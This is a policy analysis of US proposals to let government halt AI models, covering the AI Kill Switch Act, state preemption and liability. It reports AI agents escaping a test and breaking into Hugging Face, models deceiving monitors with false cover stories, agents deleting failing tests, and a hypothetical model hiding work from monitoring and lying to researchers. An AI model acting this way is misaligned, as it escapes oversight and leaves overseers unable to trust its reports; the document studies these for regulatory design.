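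Bad security is also a reason to slow down. Lifland and colleagues argue that if companies race to build superhuman AI, China could get it almost as soon as an American company built it. If companies used a slowdown to fix their security, the United States might have a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrived. Slower American progress would also give China less to copy in the meantime.

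The lead is therefore probably long enough for about a year of pacing, the low end of what Amodei asked for in September. Two years would require much better security and much less copying, and the three chip bills would provide neither. The many years Lifland wants would need China's agreement. So far, the two governments have taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei applauds. Each could use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to check whether the other had stopped training.

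## Government power to block or halt a model

A capability threshold slows a company down only if someone can stop the company from crossing it. Amodei's second principle would give the government halt authority, a legal power to block or stop the release, training or internal use of a model. This authority can take five forms.

- **Refusing a release.** Officials don't let the company sell or publish a finished model. Customers lose nothing they already had.
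- **Stopping training.** Officials forbid or interrupt a training run, so they have to judge a model that is at best half built.
- **Stopping internal use.** The company may keep the model but not run it for its own work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has obeyed.
- **Recalling a released model.** Customers lose a model that they may have built products on.
- **Emergency shutdown.** The company switches the model off everywhere within hours, usually because it is already doing harm. Any argument about whether that was right comes afterwards.

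In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants officials to use the power under a "well-defined administrative process", so that they can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He doesn't mention recalls or emergency shutdowns in the passage, though a government that could block a release would presumably want to reverse one if it discovered a danger later.

The power over training is the boldest part of the proposal. On 10 June, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) described an earlier version of the request, which concerned deployments. Officials can test a finished model before deciding whether anyone may deploy it, but a decision made before a training run has to rest on predictions.

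### The argument for the power

The argument for halt authority has four premises:

1. Some models endanger the public even if nobody outside the company can use them.
2. Companies can't all be trusted to hold such models back.
3. Officials can judge which models are too dangerous.
4. Good procedure can keep officials from abusing the power.

If all four are true, the government should be able to stop a dangerous model at any stage.

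The July attack supports the premise that a model can be dangerous before its release. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model that OpenAI had not yet released. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), complaining that companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents. They asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

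Officials need some way to keep a model switched off while the company doesn't know how its agents got out or can't promise that a repair will hold. For most incidents, it seems right to order the company to fix the test environment and leave the model alone. A skeptic could argue that this applies to the July failure because it was mostly a failure of containment: OpenAI was running a test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and the same models would have harmed nobody if the test environment had held.

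OpenAI has shown that a company can choose to withhold a model. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

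OpenAI gave up a major release in a close race, apparently without any official ordering it to. That is evidence against the claim that companies will always put the race first. But the argument for government power assumes only that not all companies can be trusted, and one careless company is enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have made the same decision with more money at stake. Shelving a release is also only one of the five kinds of halt, and OpenAI could still have used GPT-6.1 Astra for research.

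Amodei hopes that a proper process will prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland expects contested judgment calls under any process. Even a fair process doesn't help much if nobody involved knows how to measure the risk.

Even fairly accurate tests would produce a lot of mistaken halts. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new frontier models are too dangerous to run, and that the tests catch 4 of those 5 but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. (These numbers are invented; nobody knows the real ones.) Officials would halt 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of halts would be mistakes, even though the tests were right about 90% of the time. Companies would have good reason to fight most halts, and officials might stop ordering them after losing a few of those fights.

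Lifland still thinks the government should have the power. He grants that there are "many huge problems" with it, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest. This is reasonable if a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. But a false alarm does more harm the longer the halt lasts. A company halted for two weeks loses some revenue and a little of its lead, while one halted for six months could lose the race. So if the tests are poor, halts should be short, and officials should have to run more tests before renewing one.

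The effect of halt authority also depends on who has the burden of proof. It could become a pause if companies must prove that their models are safe, while uncertainty favors the company if the government must prove that a model is dangerous. Amodei would let officials block models that pose an unacceptable risk, which seems to put the burden on the government, but he doesn't define "unacceptable". Anthropic's leaked October draft set a much higher threshold by requiring an imminent risk.

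**Preventing abuse.** In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to sanction those companies has few clear limits. Londono worries most about constitutionally protected expression, because an official who disliked a chatbot's answers on politics or the company's chief executive could call the model unsafe.

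Published criteria, written reasons and a right to go to court would all make it harder for officials to abuse the power to halt a model. But these safeguards work slowly, and the leading company is only a few months ahead. If a judge ruled after four months that a halt was unlawful, the company could sell its model again, but its competitors would have caught up. An official could therefore punish the company even if the government lost the case. Procedure can reduce abuse but not rule it out. Emergency powers are the hardest to control because the hearing comes after the order.

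### What happened in June 2026

The Trump administration had already used something close to halt authority, without any new law from Congress.

In early June, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so companies would not need official permission to release a model.

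On 12 June, two days after Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block deployments, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of the company's own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The company said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

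The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Roll Call quotes the company. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after they were suspended.

This was in effect a recall. The department had used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law written to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, and Americans lost access too. The act provides very little of the process Amodei wants. It exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public notice and from ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

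Outsiders can't tell whether officials judged the risk correctly. Researchers regularly find ways around the safeguards of released models, and few models would stay on sale if one such method were enough to justify a recall. This method may have been unusually dangerous, but without a published standard, outsiders can't know what the models failed in June or what they had passed by July.

According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two think-tank critics of the takedown, called the debate about Anthropic "no surprise" but objected to "this escalation of government intervention". They addressed their objection to people who disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation as well.

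*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which supports this view. Companies now know that officials may ask them to hold a model back and can take a model off the market if a company refuses. The administration hasn't published its framework, so it isn't clear which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

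"Licensing" fairly describes the effect, but a real licensing system would be more predictable, because applicants usually know what they have to show and can appeal a refusal. In June, the government imposed the controls after Anthropic had already launched its model.

These events help Amodei's case in one way. Some people oppose halt authority because they don't trust the government with it, but the government already has a version with fewer limits than he proposes. A new law wouldn't remove the existing power, so an official could use whichever law had fewer requirements unless Congress also made the new procedure the only way to halt a model over domestic safety risks.

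### The bills in Congress

Several groups of lawmakers have made their own proposals for a government power to halt a model, and they disagree about almost every part of it. In the table, "not stated" means the sponsors or negotiators haven't made that detail public in the documents and reports discussed below.

| Proposal | Who may act | On what finding | For how long | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
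| Amodei's principle | The government; no agency named | Unacceptable risk to the public | Not stated | A defined administrative process |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated | Serious and immediate danger | Not stated | "Due process"; no details |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
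| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | The developer hasn't complied with the testing program | Until it complies | Presumably an ordinary lawsuit |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government; details unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Not stated | Federal court |

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. The bill would require frontier companies to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their models, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy says it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

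Jacobs calls the halt power "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is much narrower than Amodei's principle. If a model would probably help terrorists build a weapon within a year, the risk might well be unacceptable, but it would be hard to call immediate.

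In the release, the sponsors promise strong oversight and due process but do not say which official would act or how long a halt could last. Beyer says they are still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text. How effective the power is will depend on those details and on the meaning of "immediate", which could be that harm will follow within days or only that nothing is preventing it.

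#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill is now in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

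The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, has two main parts. The first would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, cut off users, or suspend particular accounts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees this ability.

The other part is the power to give orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred, and any order would have to be proportionate to it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

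- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

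None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing.

The bill provides for recalls and emergency shutdowns, but the Secretary could act only after an incident. It gives no general power to refuse a release or stop a training run in advance. For example, if a test showed that a new model could design a pandemic virus, the Secretary couldn't block its release.

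In another respect, the power is much broader than its sponsors suggest. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarizes a loss-of-control scenario as an unintended "risky action". But the bill's definition of such a scenario doesn't require any minimum level of risk. If a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests instead, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Models often do things like this, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find an incident. The company's main protection would then be the proportionality requirement, which a court might take months to apply.

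An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

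A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. The daily maximum is 20 times the maximum for breaking the evaluation rules in the July FRONTIER Act.

The bill is less clear about which companies it covers. A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company counts as a "covered entity" if it offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model released in March 2027 couldn't bring its developer under the law until January 2028, and by then the company would probably have replaced it. The drafters may have meant a company's whole family of models, and they should make that explicit.

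Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the attack that inspired it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The exception for testing may not apply, though, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

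#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, long before the other proposals. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program to test the most powerful AI systems. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and model weights, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for noncompliance at at least $1 million a day.

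Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan that would require developers to submit a model for testing before putting it on the market. The government could insist on testing but could not block a release because of the results, so a company that cooperated fully and got terrible results could still release its model. The Secretary would report the problem to Congress and recommend each year how the government should oversee advanced AI.

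Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) likewise says that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal regulatory power over developers. But its reviewer thinks that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to de facto regulation and would certainly grow into formal regulation. The reviewer also notes that the bill provides no new money, even though the program would need some of the most sought-after engineers in the country. According to BillTrack50, the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

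The senators pressed for a vote again after the summer's incidents, arguing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Government testing would produce better evidence than companies' reports. But officials who found something alarming would have to ask Congress for the power to act on it, and Congress might take years.

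#### The Senate draft

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) relays these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

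The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Of the proposals from Congress, theirs comes closest to an ordinary power to refuse a release. On the terms Reuters reported, it wouldn't cover training or internal use.

### A model that deceives its overseers

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to run research experiments. An engineer checking the logs finds that the model hid some of its work from the monitoring system and then gave the researchers a false account of what it had done. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. The company wants to keep using the model while it investigates.

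A model could plausibly deceive its testers, since Axios's sources described unreleased models that gave human monitors a false cover story. Waiting for better evidence may not help in such a case. Testers can find out whether a model will help with a biological weapon by asking it to, but if a model is deceiving them, a good result might mean only that it has learned what they want to see. That is a strong reason to stop using the model until the company understands what went wrong.

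The proposals would deal with the case very differently:

- **Existing powers.** The voluntary framework is about access before a release, and the company isn't planning one. The Commerce Department could perhaps use export controls, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. This would disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but its American staff could go on using the model.
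- **Amodei's principle.** Officials could stop the internal use, and any training run that depended on it, if they found the risk unacceptable. They would have to decide how much deception is too much.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Officials would need to show a serious and immediate danger. One false report about an experiment probably wouldn't be enough, and the sponsors' release leaves open whether the power covers internal use at all.
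- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Hiding an action from a monitoring system is a covered incident even if nobody is hurt, and ordinary research isn't structured testing. The company would have 15 days to report it. The uncertain part is whether the bill covers a model that the company doesn't sell.
- **Hawley-Blumenthal bill.** The Energy Department could probably demand the model's weights and test it. It couldn't order the company to stop using it.
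- **Senate draft.** Officials could block a later release, but not the research.

The Kill Switch bill is ambiguous about models that a company does not sell, because it defines covered technology by development cost and covered entities by what they sell. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But a company that earns $500 million from one expensive model is a covered entity, and a second model that cost as much to develop is covered technology even if nobody can buy it. A court could read the two definitions together and let the Secretary shut down the second model. The Secretary would also have to update both definitions every year, and could settle the question then. A startup with no products would remain outside the law unless the Secretary changed the definition of a covered entity.

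Under the FRONTIER Act, the company might have to report the deception, and a corrective order under Trahan's November version could require better monitoring. That would be enough if the model had exploited a simple gap in the monitoring, but not if nobody knew why it had lied.

Only Amodei's principle clearly lets officials stop this model, but it is a single sentence that doesn't define the risk or set a time limit. It also depends on officials hearing about the case. An engineer who finds the false report may tell a manager who decides it was a harmless error. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice, and could check afterwards whether the company had stopped using the model.

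### When the weights are public

All these powers depend on the company still controlling its model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 quickly because customers reached it through Anthropic's own service. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. Officials can order the company to take down its own copy, but that does not remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

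The Kill Switch bill is poorly suited to open-weight models. As written, it wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights and sold no access to the model, or a business that earned less than $500 million from running a copy for customers. The Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions. Later rules could therefore cover more of these companies, but they wouldn't make it possible to recall copies already downloaded.

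The bill could also ban large companies from publishing the weights of their most expensive models, which its sponsors may not have intended. A covered entity would have to maintain the ability to shut its technology down. A large company that both sold access to a model and published the weights couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the rule would ban publication if regulators applied it strictly. If they applied it only to copies the company runs, the kill switch would stop very little once the model had spread.

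To block a model with public weights, the government has to act before publication. If officials wrongly allow a company to sell access to a dangerous model, they can recall it, as they did in June. They can't undo the publication of weights, so it would make sense to require stronger evidence of safety before allowing it. Thieves could also publish a model's weights, and a developer abroad could publish its own without US approval.

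## State laws and liability under a federal bill

Under the proposals discussed so far, the federal government would have the power to halt a model, but states regulate frontier models too. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and other states have followed. Any federal bill has to settle whether to displace these laws, which lawyers call preemption, or leave them in force.

Suppose a federal law gives AI companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while one state gives them only 24. The fate of the 24-hour rule depends on what Congress chooses:

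- **Full preemption.** Congress bars states from regulating AI models at all. The 24-hour rule disappears, and so does every other state rule on AI models, including rules on subjects the federal law never mentions.
- **Narrow preemption.** Congress bars state rules on named subjects only. If incident reporting is one of them, the 24-hour rule disappears, but the state's law on chatbots for children survives.
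- **A federal floor.** Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed. The company has 24 hours to report to that state and 72 hours to report to the federal government. It would probably send both the same report within 24 hours.

Even when it sets only a floor, federal law overrides a state rule if nobody could obey both. The two deadlines don't conflict, because a company can meet both by reporting by the earlier one. A state would create a conflict if it made companies publish details that federal law keeps secret.

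### Amodei's position

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants a federal bill to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to block state regulation of AI without setting any federal rules. According to Parekh, he also intends his five principles to guide laws in the states and in other countries. The words "primarily" and "most" allow exceptions, so he could accept a bill that overrode a few state rules without contradicting himself.

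People who agree with Amodei about broad preemption disagree about the exceptions. Mowshowitz would leave states almost entirely free to regulate frontier models, but sees room for preemption on content labeling, deepfakes and child safety. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, took nearly the opposite position at a Washington debate on 1 December. He wanted states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

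### Lawsuits

Amodei thinks compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from tort liability, which is the duty to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Suppose an AI company files every report that federal law requires but ignores an engineer's warning that its agents can get out of their test environment. If an agent then escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, Amodei would let the hospital sue. The court would hear about the engineer's warning along with any reports the company offered as evidence of care.

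He wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. If a court found the company 70% responsible and the hospital's security contractor 30%, the company would pay 70% of the damages. This is milder than strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was.

Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz thinks lawsuits are enough by themselves. Mowshowitz points out that a company can't pay out more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid one a hundred times worse.

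A federal law can also weaken liability without mentioning it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a law barring states from adding "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked most injury suits over those devices, because a finding of negligence imposes a requirement. If Congress used similar words for AI, the hospital could lose its suit before anyone heard the evidence. A bill that follows Amodei's principle would therefore need a clause expressly preserving such suits.

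The July version of the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't block the hospital's suit. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, states could keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. But the bill would give licensed evaluators near-total immunity over catastrophes. Amodei says AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, which seems to rule out this immunity, even though it doesn't cover the AI companies themselves.

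### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, notes that developers must tell those employees about their rights and give them a way to report problems anonymously inside the company.

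New York's RAISE Act has a similar design and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which adds independent audits and was awaiting the governor's signature in June. In Utah, Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026, after the White House called it unfixable. He plans to bring it back.

| | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Maximum penalty |
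|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

On this one measure, the July bill is stricter than California's law and matches New York's, so preemption wouldn't always mean a weaker rule. States would mainly lose the freedom to pass stricter laws later. The existing laws mostly require disclosure, and none includes anything close to Amodei's waiting period. If Congress rejects his principles, the states are the obvious place for him to try next.

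### The case for one national standard

At the December debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that differing state rules impose costs on companies that operate nationwide. Some online safety laws, for instance, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States might also define AI products differently. Schruers thinks that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

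Londono of the Cato Institute draws a similar lesson from other digital technologies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, he argues that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". He calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

This argument is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. The state frontier laws put their heaviest duties on large developers, so they place little burden on small businesses. The laws also closely resemble one another, and a large frontier developer can easily file the same incident report in three places.

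Qualified outside evaluators are scarce. If ten states each required their own team inside every frontier company, METR and its peers couldn't supply them all, and the companies would spend a lot of time answering the same questions. Supporters of a federal floor should probably concede this point and let one set of evaluators report to every government.

**National security** is the other main argument. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must act decisively now to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. The White House goes further. Its framework for legislation, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the grounds that development is "an inherently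 interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and security. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could control their own use of AI.

The security argument is convincing for some of the measures in Amodei's plan. A governor doesn't have the intelligence reports needed to judge how close China is to catching up, and can't negotiate with Beijing. Because several of the leading companies are based in California, a 90-day waiting period there could slow much of the American industry, and voters in other states would have had no say. The argument is much weaker against a rule requiring companies to report accidents to state officials.

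It also matters whether Congress has acted. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts on AI, states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. This is consistent with Arnold and Amdur's claim that Congress should lead, which doesn't by itself mean that states should stop before Congress acts.

### The order of December 2025

The administration has already tried to restrain the states without Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for similar language. They failed to pass it, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

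The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and to make some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws. It also asked the president's advisers to draft for Congress a federal standard that would preempt state laws.

None of this repeals SB 53. A president can order the government's lawyers to sue California, but to strike down the law, a court would have to find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Parekh notes that Republican-run and Democratic-run states kept legislating anyway. The administration therefore still needs Congress to preempt state laws, so preemption has value in a negotiation.

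### How the House drafts changed

The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would have left in place laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

That line is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to how a chatbot is trained or tested before release might not. The draft also reached beyond catastrophic risk. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists a California law on summaries of training data among the laws the draft would displace, along with part of another on watermarking AI-generated images,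 audio and video. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced the mandatory watermarks.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, according to a release on Capitol Releases. The July bill replaced the general ban on state regulation of AI development with preemption on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States couldn't add duties on those subjects, so the bill would set a ceiling there, although PolicyRisk describes it as a national floor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws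 the bill would displace.

The three subjects also cover more than their names suggest. In the U.S. House text, "auditing" includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer get outside approval before training or releasing a model. It also includes requirements to give outsiders access to a model. A state could perhaps still require a waiting period, which isn't on the list, but it would struggle to enforce one because it couldn't make a company let auditors check whether the new model was doing research.

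In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal reporting rules. But the US Attorney General could take over by filing a federal case over the same violation. While that case was pending, the state could not start its own and would have to pause any it had already started. If the federal case ended in a lenient but binding settlement, the state might never be able to pursue its own case.

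The timing could also leave a gap. If the July bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December to set up its system for incident reports, and companies would have until July 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. If preemption began immediately, California could lose its reporting rule up to six months before a federal one replaced it. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts.

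By November the direction had reversed, and both Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would let states keep stronger rules. Neither was released with bill text. "Stronger" will need a careful definition, because a state rule can be tougher in one way and weaker in another. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only after someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers near misses.

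### Is preemption the price of a law?

Preemption is probably one of Trump's conditions for signing a federal bill. His administration has asked for preemption in an executive order and in its framework for Congress. In June, press reports suggested that the White House was considering a bargain in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills in exchange for some preemption. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* urged the companies to refuse. If the reports were right, the White House is willing to trade for preemption and might accept some federal rules to get it.

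Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the new Congress has an opening for light-touch rules, because a bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Mandatory waiting periods and a power to stop training runs aren't light-touch, so a bill that includes them could face a veto even if Democrats concede preemption of state laws.

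The evidence on Republican votes in Congress is more mixed. Obernolte presented a uniform national standard as one of the main benefits of the July bill, and he may not support a version without it. Trahan also praised "a single, clear national standard" in July. She released her revision 16 days after her party won Congress, which suggests that preemption had been a concession to get Republican support. Criticism from groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation may also have influenced her.

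But Maloy, a Republican, has put her name to an outline that keeps stronger state rules. Nearly every Republican senator voted against the 2025 moratorium. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so the vote is an imperfect guide, but it suggests that many Republicans care about their own states' laws. Fiefia, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI," was still attacking a three-year preemption clause in December.

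By agreeing to broad preemption, Democrats would lose state laws as a fallback. The Commerce Department would write and enforce the federal rules under a president who has dismissed calls for AI regulation. If the department wrote weak rules or missed its deadlines, states couldn't fill the gap. Even if preemption lasted only three years, states would spend about two of them waiting to find out whether the federal system worked, because licensed evaluators would start work so slowly under the July bill.

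If negotiations fail, SB 53 stays in force and other states can copy or strengthen it. A weak federal law with broad preemption could leave the country with less regulation than having no federal law would. Democrats should compare any offer with continued state regulation rather than with having no rules.

If a federal bill overrode state laws, Anthropic would lose more influence than money. A single set of rules would save it some compliance work, and the state laws it would escape are fairly mild. But it would give up the chance to get its principles adopted in California or New York while Trump can veto them in Washington. Its reputation would also suffer, since critics attacked its October draft partly for overriding state laws, and Amodei has now publicly committed to a federal minimum that states can exceed.

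Democrats could still reasonably accept some preemption. A single federal system for incident reports, with the July bill's 72-hour deadline, would weaken existing state laws very little as long as it did not affect lawsuits and was running before the state duties ended. Giving up the states' power to require audits or limit training would be a much bigger concession, and Democrats should make it only in exchange for a federal law that itself requires audits and limits training.

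## Whether such a law can pass: committees, votes and the veto

Democrats need a bill before they can trade preemption for anything, and the majority leader largely controls which bills get a vote in the Senate. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Schumer won the secret ballot 38 to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The caucus has 56 senators, and it wasn't clear whether the other six were absent or abstained.

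### What Schumer and Van Hollen proposed

Van Hollen put AI at the center of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a letter in which he promised to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a joint committee with the House, and have existing committees watch the industry more closely. He wanted to require independent evaluation of the leading companies, as Amodei does, and to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches.

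That prohibition is narrower than a ban on all RSI, but regulators would have to predict which kinds of RSI could lead to evasion.

Schumer has been less specific. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with incoming committee chairs, and promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal, reports that two days after the election he named the effect of data centers on electricity bills as a priority for 2027. Neither statement mentions a waiting period or halt authority.

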